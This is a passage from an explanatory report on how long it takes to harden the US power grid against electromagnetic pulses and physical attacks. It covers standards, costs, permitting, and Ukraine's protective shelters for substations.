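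Congress put much of the order into law in the defence act for 2020, with deadlines in that year. When Humphreys checked on progress in December 2022, agencies had held a national exercise on time, but the Department of Homeland Security was still refining the models for a risk assessment due in March 2020, and a pilot in San Antonio due in September 2020 was still under way. The deadlines applied to federal agencies, and meeting them all would not have required a utility to install anything.

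The industry's own process began in March 2019, when NERC formed a task force. Its draft report, *EMP Task Force* (2019), recommended first deciding what the grid should be able to withstand. This was sensible, since an engineer can't choose a filter without knowing how large a surge it has to stop. But according to a summary on RTO Insider's *EMP* news page, the task force also concluded that utilities couldn't protect the grid without guaranteed ways to recover the cost and more access to classified information.

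Utilities had argued for years that protecting the grid against a nuclear pulse was the government's job. NERC told Congress in 2012 that such a pulse would be an act of war and that defending against it was a federal responsibility. The association of rural electric cooperatives made a similar point in comments collected in NERC's *Electromagnetic Pulse EMP Task Force Draft Strategic Recommendations*. It supported voluntary guidelines, but wanted more research and a settled role for the government and military before anyone considered a standard.

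That position is understandable, since a utility can't deter a nuclear attack. But the government doesn't own most of the substations, so if it won't pay for protection or require utilities to, most of the work doesn't happen. George Baker, an engineer who has long pressed for protection, told the Senate in 2019 that federal rules let transmission owners recover the cost from customers, but that power plants had no equivalent way to recover it. He also said that utilities worried about installing protection that a future standard might make obsolete. It is therefore rational for each utility to wait for a standard, and the long argument over how strong a pulse to plan for has helped prevent one from being adopted.

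By December 2024, a NERC committee had disbanded its working group on nuclear electromagnetic pulses because the industry had moved on to other priorities, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Panel Disbands EMP Working Group, OKs Guidance on Grid-forming Storage*.

Federal pilot projects have continued. The Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) lists projects at two power plants and four substations, one distribution project, and one project on a natural gas pipeline system. Some of this work covers solar storms as well as nuclear pulses. The office is working with nuclear regulators to check whether reactors could shut down safely after a pulse and keep their cores and spent fuel cool.

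The United States has roughly 12,000 power plants that supply the grid and, by a commonly quoted count, about 55,000 substations. The federal pilots cover about one power plant in 6,000 and one substation in 14,000. Most substations are small, so it is fairer to count only those with large power transformers. There are about 2,300 of these if the Department of Energy's higher count of 6,799 transformers is right and each site has three on average. The four federal substation pilots and EPRI's 19 would together make up 1 percent of them, even if unfinished projects are counted and no site appears on both lists.

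Recent federal action has done little to change this. In August 2025 the Army awarded a contract worth only $2.3 million for work on the resilience of the grid that supplies its bases, including protection against nuclear pulses (Military Aerospace, *Converge Strategies to protect military electric grid from electromagnetic pulse (EMP)*, 2025). CESER's plan for 2026 to 2030 makes hardening energy infrastructure one of its three goals, according to SecurityWeek.

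In August 2026, the White House issued a new emergency order on the grid, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (Willrich, 2026) explains that the order lets the energy secretary block transactions with foreign entities that the government considers a security risk. That could keep compromised equipment out of substations, but it doesn't shield the relays already there. FERC also rejected the coalition's complaint that year, which left the solar storm standard as the closest thing to a mandatory rule, and that standard doesn't require protection against E1.

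## How long does it take to protect substations against physical attack?

Crews can install temporary cameras and some kinds of screening at a substation within weeks, but a bullet-resistant wall around a large site usually takes a year or more. The American standard on physical security, CIP-014, applies to few substations and sets no deadline for building walls or installing cameras. Regulators approved it 19 months after gunfire disabled a large substation in California in April 2013, which was quick compared with the rule on solar storms.

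### The Metcalf shooting

The Metcalf substation, near San Jose, belongs to the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). According to California's utility regulator (CPUC 2013), bullets damaged 10 of the 11 single-phase transformers in its 500,000-volt yard and three of the four transformer banks in its 230,000-volt yard. CPUC's *PG&E Metcalf Incident* (2014) puts the cost of restoration at $15.4 million. Many press reports say the attack disabled 17 transformers, perhaps because one bank can contain three separate units.

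The regulator recorded no outages. Morgan Hill Life (2014), a local newspaper, reported that PG&E sent power through another station and asked power plants in the region to produce more. Electricity demand in California is fairly low in April, so the other routes probably had spare capacity. The same damage during a summer heatwave could have been much harder to work around.

PG&E took 27 days to bring the substation back into service, about as long as it takes, at best, to bring in a single spare transformer from elsewhere. The company could restore the whole site in that time because crews were able to repair the damaged transformers. If it had needed ten new ones, it would have had to find spares or order from manufacturers and wait its turn.

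### A rule with no completion date

On 7 March 2014, FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC shortened its usual periods for comments and voting and submitted the text in 77 days. FERC approved it on 20 November, less than nine months after the order. The first solar storm standard took 40 months from order to approval.

The standard first requires a utility to work out which of its substations are critical. An outside expert checks the list, the utility writes a security plan for each critical site, and another outside review follows. FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) gives the time allowed for each step, and the first round of deadlines follows from those intervals:

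| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The utility identifies its critical substations | By the day the standard takes effect | 1 October 2015 |
| An outside expert checks the list and the utility responds | 90 days, then 60 | 28 February 2016 |
| The utility assesses the threats and writes a security plan | 120 days | 27 June 2016 |
| An outside expert reviews the plan and the utility responds | 90 days, then 60 | 24 November 2016 |
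| Walls, cameras and other measures are in place | The utility decides | None |

During the rulemaking, the utility Entergy asked whether it had to complete the work in its plan within the 120 days. FERC replied that only the plan was due by then. Each utility carries out the work on a timetable it sets in the plan. The outside reviewer can recommend a faster timetable, but the utility can decline if it documents its reasons.

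NERC checks the plans. By February 2018 it had audited about 45 percent of the companies with critical substations and found no major failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*. NERC expected to finish the rest in 2019. The detailed findings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many walls utilities have planned or built.

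Some utilities have planned to spread the work over several years. Southern California Edison proposed to upgrade eight substations a year from 2016 through 2020, and Dominion, which serves much of Virginia, scheduled its spending on physical security until 2021, eight years after Metcalf. The Congressional Research Service attributes such delays mostly to steps before construction. A private utility may have to model the network, get money from the company's capital budget, get regulators to approve the cost and then choose a contractor. A publicly owned utility may need a vote of its board or approval from city or federal officials.

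### Which substations the standard covers

CIP-014 applies to substations at 500,000 volts or more, and to those between 200,000 and 499,000 volts with enough connections to other substations. The owner studies what would happen if an attack disabled the substation. It counts as critical only if its loss could make the grid unstable, split the grid in an uncontrolled way, or set off cascading failures.

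Few sites meet that test, because engineers design the grid to survive the loss of any one major component. The list of critical sites is secret. When FERC estimated the paperwork burden, it assumed that all 357 registered transmission owners would do the study and that about 30 would find a critical substation.

FERC considered making the list longer. NERC's first version covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability. FERC required NERC to drop or clarify "widespread," partly because utilities could have used the word to leave sites out. But FERC abandoned a proposal to let government agencies add sites to a utility's list, and said it would rely on audits. It also agreed to exclude power plants, reasoning that each is limited in size and others can make up for its loss.

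The standard therefore aims to prevent a regional collapse, and a substation can be vital to a town without being critical in this sense. In September 2016 a rifle attack on a substation in Utah cut off 13,000 rural customers for up to eight hours. The substation operated at 69,000 volts, about a third of the lowest voltage the standard covers.

### Moore County and the slow revision

On 3 December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 Duke Energy customers without power, according to Utility Dive. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026) puts the number at roughly 42,000 and adds that five undamaged substations also lost service. PG&E could route power around Metcalf, a much bigger substation, but Moore County had no such alternative. The Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that the sites there, and others attacked near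 Tacoma, Washington, later that month, had little physical security.

Twelve days after the Moore County attack, FERC told NERC to study whether the standard should cover more substations, whether its method for finding critical ones was good enough, and whether every transmission substation should have some minimum protection. In April 2023, NERC recommended neither wider coverage nor a minimum, but it found that utilities were doing their risk assessments inconsistently, sometimes without adequate technical studies.

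The revision that followed deals only with those assessments. NERC formed a drafting team in November 2023 and hoped to finish by the end of 2024, but the text went through four drafts and NERC's board did not adopt it until June 2026. FERC (2026) approved the new version, CIP-014-4, on 10 September, and it takes effect on 1 October 2028.

Utilities will have to document their methods and simulate how the grid behaves both immediately after an attack and once it has settled. They must also consider attacks that disable a neighbouring facility along with the substation. This partly corrects for studying one site at a time, but it doesn't cover simultaneous attacks on distant sites. According to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, the requirements for the security plans themselves are essentially unchanged. There is therefore still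 no deadline for construction.

The revision took 45 months from FERC's order to its approval, five times as long as the original standard took. One likely reason is that FERC set a deadline for the standard itself in 2014 but only for the study in 2022. If a utility completes its new assessment on the day the rule takes effect and finds a critical substation it had missed, the reviewed plan would be due in late November 2029, assuming the same intervals as in the first version. That is almost seven years after the Moore County attack, and construction would come later still.

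### What crews can do in weeks, and what takes longer

After Metcalf, PG&E announced a $100 million security programme for its most important substations. Utility Dive lists opaque fences, better lighting and cameras, and landscaping changes among the possible measures. In 2017 Vectren, an Indiana utility, planned to spend $2.9 million on fences, access control, video and motion detection at its critical substations.

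Utilities rarely publish costs for individual sites, so the figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a large substation with a perimeter of about one kilometre. Real sites will vary a lot.

| Measure | Cost per site | Time once funded | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, temporary lights and cameras | $30,000 to $100,000 to set up, plus wages | Days to weeks | Finding staff |
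| Opaque screening on a sound fence | $100,000 to $500,000 | 3 to 8 weeks | Materials, checking wind loads |
| New opaque fence | $500,000 to $1.5 million | 4 to 9 months | Design, permits, foundations |
| Permanent remote detection | $500,000 to $2 million | 6 to 12 months | Design, cabling, links to a control room |
| Bullet-resistant perimeter wall | $3 million to $10 million | 1 to 2 years or more | Design, permits, civil works, outages |
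| Moving a spare to a separate site | $200,000 to $1 million | 2 to 12 months | Transport permits, a new foundation |

Screening, which hides equipment but doesn't stop bullets, can be installed in a few weeks only if the existing fence can hold it. Wind blows through chain link but pushes hard against a solid surface, and a screen three metres high around this site would have an area of 3,000 square metres. If the posts are too weak, crews have to dig new foundations, which turns the job into a construction project.

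A wall needs much heavier foundations than a fence. Crews must dig them without cutting the grid of bare copper conductors buried under the substation, which carries fault current safely into the earth. They also have to connect any metal in the wall to this grid, or a person touching the wall during a fault could get a fatal shock. Cranes can't work close to live conductors, so the utility has to switch off parts of the substation in turn, usually in spring or autumn when demand is low. Missing one of these seasons can add six months to the work. The design must also leave room for air to cool the transformers and for a trailer to remove one.

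Shielding each transformer separately takes less material. If a site has four banks and each needs 40 metres of barrier, the total is 160 metres instead of 1,000. But the work takes place right beside the transformers, so it requires more outages. Manufacturers also sell transformers with built-in armour. Their add-on plates can be fitted to existing transformers, or to a new one while it is still in the factory. Sales seem to have started slowly. Siemens had announced only one order for its add-on shielding by October 2017.

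Cameras and sensors are useful mainly if somebody can respond in time. At Metcalf, police arrived 14 minutes after the fence alarm, and the attackers had already left. Detection can still help operators switch off damaged equipment before the damage gets worse, and it may deter vandals. Guards can respond faster, but they are expensive. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which at $40 an hour costs about $350,000, and ten years of that would cover the cost of a modest wall.

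Storing a spare away from the transformer it backs up keeps one attack from destroying both. A utility with an empty foundation at another site could move a spare there in a couple of months. Otherwise it has to pour a new foundation, with a basin underneath to catch leaking oil. But with the spare stored elsewhere, replacing a transformer that fails in normal use would take weeks longer.

### More walls or more spares?

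The Secure the Grid Coalition, which also wants blocking devices on thousands of transformers, asked FERC in its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023) to extend the physical security standard to more substations and to give NERC no more than 90 days to submit the text, the same limit as in 2014. The coalition argued that a coordinated attack could cause a long, widespread blackout. Companies reported nearly 1,700 physical security incidents to the industry's information-sharing centre in 2022, 10.5 percent more than the year before, though many involved intrusion or vandalism.

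NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, replied to such demands that hardening substations can be "extraordinarily expensive" and that the cost should match the risk it removes (The Rural Blog, 2023). NERC told FERC that risk varies too much by location for a uniform minimum level of protection, and that some utilities can isolate a damaged substation and quickly restore service with spares or mobile equipment. It also argued that a fixed minimum might not stop a sophisticated or coordinated attack. Panelists at an August 2023 FERC-NERC conference also opposed mandatory minimums, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-014*.

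The utilities have a good argument about cost when attackers hit only a few sites. Suppose a utility has 20 similar substations and $20 million, enough for four walls at $5 million each or two spare transformers at $10 million each. If attackers target one transformer at random, there is a one-in-five chance that a wall protects it, whereas a compatible spare could replace it at any of the 20 sites. If they attack ten sites at random, the walls save two transformers on average and the spares replace two, but the walls spare customers a wait of at least several weeks for a replacement. Walls are less useful if attackers avoid the sites that have them, unless those four sites are the most important to the region.

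Redundancy can be cheaper still. In 2017 PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, sought approval to spend $450,000 rearranging a 500,000-volt substation to comply with CIP-014. NERC officials told the Congressional Research Service that some utilities were considering new lines that would make particular substations less critical. Redundancy also helps after storms and ordinary breakdowns, which are far more common than attacks. But a new line costs much more than rearranging a substation and can take many years to build.

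The argument for relying on spares instead of walls is weaker while factories have long queues, because a utility could probably finish a wall before a newly ordered spare arrived. The argument also depends on attacks staying small. A utility that cites spares as its reason for not building walls should be able to show that it already has suitable spares stored elsewhere.

A minimum standard could allow opaque screening in place of walls at some sites. About 2,300 substations have large transformers. Walls at $5 million each would cost $11.5 billion, while screening at $300,000 each would cost about $690 million. Screening wouldn't stop a determined attacker but might frustrate a casual one. Screening all 2,300 sites would take almost ten years if 30 large utilities each completed eight a year, the rate that Southern California Edison proposed.

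## How much of the delay comes from permits and construction?

Permits cause most of the delay for a new long-distance power line, but very little for work inside an existing substation. Large American lines have taken about ten years on average to get their permits, and crews can then build one in about three. Most hardening happens at existing substations, where the pace depends far more on when operators can switch equipment off, how many trained crews are available and who will pay.

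### How long environmental reviews take

New transmission lines can help harden a grid by giving power another route around a damaged substation. To build one, a developer needs land rights along the whole route and usually approval from each state the line crosses. If the line crosses federal land or needs some other federal permit, a federal agency must also review it under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

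Most of these reviews are short. A categorical exclusion exempts a class of projects that the agency has already found to do little harm. If the agency isn't sure how serious a project's effects would be, it writes a fairly brief environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, it writes a full environmental impact statement, which compares the project with alternatives and is open to public comment. The agency then announces its choice in a record of decision. Full statements make up about 1 percent of reviews, according to the Council on Environmental Quality (2025), the White House office that oversees the process. However, a long power line across federal land will usually need one.

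The Council on Environmental Quality (2018) studied 1,161 environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2017. The median time from the notice that opens a review to the record of decision was 3.6 years, and the mean was 4.5. Newer figures stop at the final statement and leave out the wait for a decision, so comparing them with the 2018 study exaggerates how much reviews have sped up. The median to the final statement was 2.4 years for those finished between 2021 and 2024, and the council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives 2.2 years for 2024 alone. By a consistent measure, the median fell by 28 percent between 2020 and 2024.

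The Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026) cites a Department of Energy study of more than thirty power lines that developers began after 2005. The lines took around ten years on average to receive every permit, and many took fifteen or more. If a typical environmental impact statement takes three or four years, most of the ten years is spent on something else. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends environmental regulation, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

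### SunZia, from application to service

SunZia is a 550-mile line that carries wind power from central New Mexico to Arizona, and from there to California. Its developer first applied in 2008 to the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West.

| Date | Step | Years since application |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Developer applies to cross federal land | 0 |
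| May 2009 | Bureau opens its environmental review | 0.7 |
| June 2013 | Bureau publishes the final impact statement | 4.8 |
| January 2015 | Bureau approves the route | 6.3 |
| February 2016 | Arizona regulators approve the line | 7.4 |
| September 2018 | New Mexico regulators reject the application | 10.0 |
| June 2021 | Bureau opens a second review, for a changed route | 12.8 |
| May 2023 | Bureau approves the new route | 14.7 |
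| September 2023 | Construction begins | 15.0 |
| January 2024 | Tribes and conservation groups sue | 15.3 |
| June 2026 | Line and wind farm in full operation | 17.8 |

The last date comes from *Pattern Energy launches SunZia energy project in US* (Pattanaik, 2026). Accounts that give a total of 20 years, such as *How the biggest renewable energy project in US history finally got built* (Herschander, 2026), also count the planning before the application.

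The two federal reviews, from opening notice to decision, took seven years and seven months, or 43 percent of the time since the application. Construction took 15 percent, even though it included a 916-turbine wind farm, which the company was still testing in April 2026 (Storrow, 2026, *Largest US renewable project begins generating electricity*). The other 42 percent was spent preparing applications, seeking state approval, changing the route, and finding customers and money.

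The first review was slow partly because the Defense Department feared that the line would interfere with tests at White Sands Missile Range. After publishing its final statement, the bureau took another 19 months to approve the route. New Mexico's regulators later rejected the project because the application didn't describe the route in enough detail, but let the developer reapply. A strict two-year limit on the first federal review would have saved less than four years, so the project would still have taken about fourteen.

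Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico often cites the SunZia transmission line as an example of nearly two decades of permitting and legal challenges (St. John, 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*). Permitting took far more of that time than the 2024 lawsuit, in which tribes argued that the government had not properly consulted them about a valley with important cultural sites. A judge refused to halt the work, and crews kept building even after an appeals court revived the case in May 2025.

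### New rules for new lines

Several recent changes should make federal reviews faster, including the Supreme Court's May 2025 ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had rejected the government's impact statement, which was more than 3,600 pages long, because it included too little about the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled that judges must give agencies wide discretion over what to study, and that an agency doesn't have to analyse the effects of separate projects. Agencies had been writing very long statements partly to protect themselves in court, so they can now write shorter ones. The ruling doesn't affect state regulators, who caused much of SunZia's delay.

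The Department of Energy had already tried to speed up federal permitting for power lines. Under a rule it issued in 2024, the department coordinates all the federal permits for a large interstate line and sets a two-year schedule for them. Developers must first gather information about the route in a preparatory stage, so the whole process takes longer than two years. The idea of a two-year target is older than the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress* describes two-year goals for federal infrastructure projects that cost more than $200 million and need several permits.

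The largest change is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 (Portuondo, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, 2026). The act cut the time opponents have to challenge a project's federal review in court from six years to 150 days, and only people who took part in the public comment period can now sue, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). A court that finds a mistake can send the review back for correction but can't cancel the project's approval.

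These limits will help some lines much more than others. In a sample of major projects that agencies reviewed between 2010 and 2018, opponents sued over 31 percent of the transmission lines before construction, so most had no such lawsuit to shorten. If a 150-day limit had applied to the tribes' claims over SunZia, it would have expired in October 2023, three months before they sued. But their lawsuit did not stop construction, so blocking it would have saved little time.

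The law may do more about delays caused by states. St. John explains that if a state has neither approved nor rejected a line after a year, the developer can ask FERC to approve it instead. Congress first gave FERC a version of this power in 2005, but court rulings made it nearly unusable. The change may not have helped SunZia, because New Mexico did reach a decision.

Any benefit will take time. Agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. That deadline comes only about two years after the White House withdrew the government-wide rules they had followed for decades, a change described in the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*. If a developer applies in 2027 and gets every permit in five years, half the historical average of ten, construction could start in 2032 and the line could carry power in about 2035.

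Utilities can add capacity sooner by putting better cables on existing towers, which engineers call reconductoring. The new law exempts this work from federal environmental review. St. John cites a 2024 report by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab, which found that widespread reconductoring could quadruple the pace at which the country adds transmission capacity by 2035. After an attack, operators could send more power along the surviving lines. But the new cables end at the same substations as the old ones, so they don't provide a way around a destroyed substation.

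Germany's experience suggests that putting one national authority in charge doesn't guarantee speed. SuedLink, a cable of about 700 kilometres, will carry wind power from the north of the country to the south. Parliament declared it necessary in 2013, and its builders planned to finish in 2022. A federal regulator approves the whole route, so no single state can block it. But residents objected to large pylons, and in 2015 parliament gave priority to underground cables, so the planners had to start again on the route. Construction began in 2023, and the builders now expect to finish in 2028. The ten years between the law and the start of construction were fewer than SunZia's fifteen, but still far too long for a line needed before an emergency.

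### Work inside an existing substation

NEPA applies only when a federal agency carries out, pays for or has to approve a project. A private utility that uses its own money to replace equipment on its own land usually needs no federal environmental review. The federal government is involved at substations it owns, such as those of the Western Area Power Administration, and in projects it funds.

Even then, a full review is rare. The Department of Energy has a categorical exclusion for changes within the developed area of an existing site, such as replacing transformers and circuit breakers. Officials check for complications, such as a protected species or a historic building, and can often finish within weeks. The new law excludes more work. *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analysis of the Senate bill that lists some small infrastructure repairs under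 $10 million among the work the bill would exclude. Neutral blocking devices, screening and most walls cost less than that, though not all would count as repairs. Few of these projects were waiting for a federal review, so the new exclusion will probably save little time.

Local permits matter more. A wall or a new control building may need a building permit, and a tall wall near houses may need a zoning hearing. Construction that disturbs an acre or more generally needs a permit to control muddy runoff. Building a wall around a site with a one-kilometre perimeter would disturb more than an acre if crews dug up a strip five metres wide. These permits typically take weeks or months, and engineers can apply for them while they finish the design or wait for equipment.

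The solar storm standard's deadlines, including four years for hardware, are a rough official estimate of how long work at existing sites takes. According to NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2020), FERC also ordered a report on how often and why utilities miss these deadlines. The report was due within a year of the standard's last requirement taking effect, well before the first hardware deadlines, so it could provide little evidence about what delays construction.

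### Waiting for mild weather and trained crews

Before crews can work safely on a transformer or its connections, operators have to switch it off. The rest of the grid must then carry its load and still be able to keep running if something else fails. Most of this work therefore has to fit into spring and autumn, when demand is lower. Power plants also shut down for maintenance in those seasons, so operators can't approve every request. They often want months of notice for a long outage, and may cancel it at the last minute if a heatwave arrives or a line fails.

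Suppose a region has 60 substations, and operators can allow work at two of them at a time during 20 mild weeks a year. That gives 40 site-weeks a year. If each substation needs a blocking device, new relays and a wall, and each job requires a separate two-week outage, the programme needs 360 site-weeks and takes nine years. Hiring more crews wouldn't help, because operators still couldn't switch off a third substation at the same time.

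Doing the three jobs together would save a lot of time. If crews could finish them all in one three-week outage, the programme would need 180 site-weeks and take four and a half years. A utility can only do this if it plans the measures together and has all the equipment ready, so a late delivery of relays might also delay the wall. Coordination is harder because solar storms, nuclear pulses and physical attacks have separate standards or none.

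Seasonal work also worsens the shortage of skilled workers. Fitting a year's work into 20 weeks takes 2.6 times as many crews as spreading it over 52, and neighbouring utilities want the same contractors in the same weeks. Relay technicians and high-voltage electricians need years of training. When a hurricane hits, many line crews leave planned jobs to restore power elsewhere. Steady funding over several years would give contractors a reason to train more people, whereas a sudden two-year programme would mostly raise the price of hiring those already trained.

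Some hardening work doesn't have to wait for an outage. Crews can pour foundations well away from live equipment, build and test a relay enclosure in a workshop, or put up cameras in any season. A utility that does as much as possible beforehand needs a shorter outage and can fit more sites into each spring and autumn.

### Road permits in every state

The normal weight limit for a truck on American interstate highways is 80,000 pounds. A 400,000-pound transformer is five times that limit before counting the trailer, so the hauler needs a special permit from every state on the route. State engineers check whether each bridge can take the load, and local officials may require police escorts or limit travel to certain hours. A permit for a very heavy load can take from several days to several weeks to approve.

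A haulier can apply to several states at once, so five two-week reviews need not take ten weeks. But if one state rejects a bridge and the truck has to cross the border somewhere else, the next state has to check a different road, which could add another two weeks. Many permits are valid for only a few days, so a late crane or a broken trailer can force the haulier to apply again.

Seasonal road limits can also delay a transformer's delivery. Several northern states reduce the weight they allow on some roads in early spring, because thawing ground weakens the pavement. These limits can take effect just as operators are ready to switch off the old transformer. The utility can avoid this delay by moving the new one in winter and storing it at the substation.

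Road permits add little to the total delay when a factory takes more than two years to deliver. They matter much more for a spare, which a utility might otherwise install within a month or two. A utility could ask states to check likely routes in advance, as it could with railway clearances, but it would have to repeat the checks as bridges age.

### Who pays for prevention?

Most private American utilities can't raise their prices without approval from a regulator. For a piece of equipment, the yearly charge to customers is roughly:

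yearly charge = (remaining value × allowed rate of return) + depreciation + running costs

A utility that buys a $10 million spare transformer with an accounting life of 40 years would charge customers $250,000 a year for depreciation. At a 7 percent return, it would also collect $700,000 in the first year, for a total of $950,000 before taxes and storage, or about 95 cents per customer if it has a million customers. If the regulator rejects the purchase, shareholders bear the cost.

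Regulators generally ask whether the spending was prudent and whether the equipment is "used and useful", meaning that it serves customers. A utility replacing a burnt-out transformer can easily show both, because customers need the power and the new transformer serves them as soon as crews connect it. Many states also let utilities recover the cost of repairs after a major storm through a separate charge, sometimes spread over many years with bonds.

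Prevention is harder to justify because a spare may sit in a warehouse for 20 years and a wall may never have to stop a bullet. The utility has to persuade the regulator that a rare event is likely enough to warrant the expense, often without a reliable estimate of its probability and without being able to discuss security details in public.

Utilities therefore have a weak incentive to buy protection. A regulator may call the spending wasteful, whereas a utility that goes without protection can usually charge customers for repairs after a blackout, and those customers also bear most of the blackout's harm. Regulators have good reason to be careful, though, because utilities earn a return on what they build and can profit from expensive projects that do customers little good.

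Regulators often take most of a year to decide a utility's request to raise prices, and a cautious utility may wait for the decision before ordering a transformer. If the decision takes one year and the manufacturer's lead time is two and a half years, the transformer would arrive three and a half years after the utility decided it needed one. In that case, faster approval would save as much time as an equal cut in the manufacturer's lead time.

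Some regulators have made prevention easier to fund. FERC sets the charges for much of the interstate transmission system, and many owners update them every year under an agreed formula instead of arguing a full rate case. In 2016, FERC accepted subscriptions to Grid Assurance's shared stock of spares as a prudent expense. A 2019 Florida law lets utilities file ten-year plans to protect their lines against storms and recover the approved costs through a yearly charge. Regulators still check the spending, but a utility knows before it starts how it will recover the money. Other states could do the same for spares, walls and blocking devices without waiting for a national standard.

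### Approvals and times for each measure

The times below are rough estimates for one site, counted from the utility's decision to go ahead. They assume no emergency waivers. The range for a new transformer comes from NIAC.

| Measure | Approvals it usually needs | Usual time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operating procedures or relay settings | Utility's engineers, sometimes the grid operator | Weeks to months | Studies and training |
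| Cameras or screening on a sound fence | Often none, sometimes a local permit | Weeks to a year | Design and installation |
| Bullet-resistant wall | Local permits, outages, cost recovery | 1 to 2 years or more | Outages and construction |
| Neutral blocking device | Network study, outage, cost recovery | 1 to 2 years | Studies, delivery and outages |
| Shielding for relays against a nuclear pulse | Outages, cost recovery, sometimes a building permit | 1.5 to 3 years | Testing, design and outages |
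| Installing an existing spare from elsewhere | Road permits or rail clearance, sometimes approval of the sale | 1 to 12 months | Transport |
| New large transformer at an existing site | Road permits or rail clearance, outage, cost recovery | 2 to 4 years | Factory queue |
| New cables on existing towers | Outages, cost recovery, sometimes state approval | 1.5 to 3 years | Outages and construction |
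| New substation | Land purchase, local or state approval, sometimes federal review | 3 to 6 years | Permits and equipment |
| New long-distance line | Land rights, state approvals, often a full federal review | 10 to 18 years | Permits and disputes over the route |

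## How much faster can the work go in an emergency?

Governments have sometimes finished construction projects years ahead of the normal schedule by suspending permit rules, paying up front and giving the work top priority. These measures do much less to speed up the supply of equipment still to be built. Within a few months, a country could stack sandbags, move spares, bring in generators and change how operators run the grid. But the only large transformers it could add would be those already in storage or well along in production.

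### Sandbags and concrete in Ukraine

Russia began mass missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022. Two months later, the government told the military and the emergency service to develop standard protective structures and list the most important substations, according to *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news site Censor.net. In the summer of 2023, officials settled on three levels of protection and divided the work between Ukrenergo, the national transmission company, and a state construction agency.

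| Level | Structure | Meant to stop | Progress by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with rock or sand) | Flying fragments | Around key equipment since 2023 |
| II | Concrete shelter around each transformer | Attack drones | 69 transformers moved in and reconnected, about 50 more under way |
| III | Very large permanent shelter | Direct hits by individual missiles | None finished |

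Ukrenergo put sandbags and gabions around its key equipment within months, before it started on concrete in the second half of 2023. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025) reports that 90 facilities in 21 regions have this protection. Rock-filled gabions also stop rifle bullets, so an American utility with no time to build a wall could use them as a stopgap, with room left for cooling air and safe clearance around live parts.

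The concrete shelters took years. Crews finished two or three a month on average, partly because they had to switch equipment off to work on it. A member of Ukrenergo's supervisory board said the company couldn't build everywhere at once because the substations had to keep supplying electricity (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo completes 1st stage of passive protection for critical equipment* (2025)). The same constraint slows hardening in peacetime, and martial law didn't remove it. Air-raid alerts also kept stopping work near the front.

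Some of the delay was avoidable. Ukrenergo and the emergency service didn't agree on a single list of design requirements until August 2024, 20 months after the government's first order. The state construction agency spent only 71 percent of the money it was allocated from 2023 to 2025, and a parliamentary commission found that it paid three to four times market prices. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research centre, also blamed complacency, saying that "almost everyone relaxed" after the country got through one winter with few power cuts.

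The largest shelters, Level III, were too expensive to finish. The contracts came to 98 billion hryvnias for 22 substations, five times as much as the agency's Level II contracts for the same number of substations. Foreign partners wouldn't pay until someone had tested the design. UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun* reports that the government decided to complete only one or two, and those were still unfinished a year later.

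The ordinary concrete shelters seem to work well. The commission recorded only one case of a missile breaking through a finished shelter and destroying the transformer inside, while several transformers were lost at sites with unfinished shelters. The energy minister said that some shelters had withstood as many as 20 drone hits, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. Ministers have an interest in praising a project they paid for, but the commission also judged the shelters effective, even though it was highly critical of the spending.

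Ukraine also didn't need to protect every transformer. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, the former head of Ukrenergo, said in November 2025 that more than 70 of its 160 to 180 large transformers had concrete shelters, and that the whole fleet could carry two to three times what the country consumed (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters* (2025)). Seventy is about 41 percent of the fleet, so if they were of average size and in the right places, they could carry 80 to 120 percent of consumption. Work on the others has continued, and Ukrinform's *Second level of protection for energy facilities underway at over 210 sites* describes construction at 84 substations and 134 separate pieces of critical equipment.

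Ukraine has also started moving substations underground. Ukrenergo finished the first in 2026 and was working on a second, at tens of millions of dollars each, according to IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*.

Replacing destroyed transformers was harder than building shelters for those still intact. Ukrenergo raised €725 million from abroad, including about €312 million for shelters and some for reserve equipment. Other countries donated transformers, but much of Ukraine's grid runs at 330,000 and 750,000 volts, while most of the European Union uses 220,000 and 400,000. Lithuania could send compatible used transformers because the Baltic states also inherited 330,000-volt grids from the Soviet Union. For new transformers, Ukrenergo depended on factories that already had other customers waiting.

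### Germany's first gas terminal

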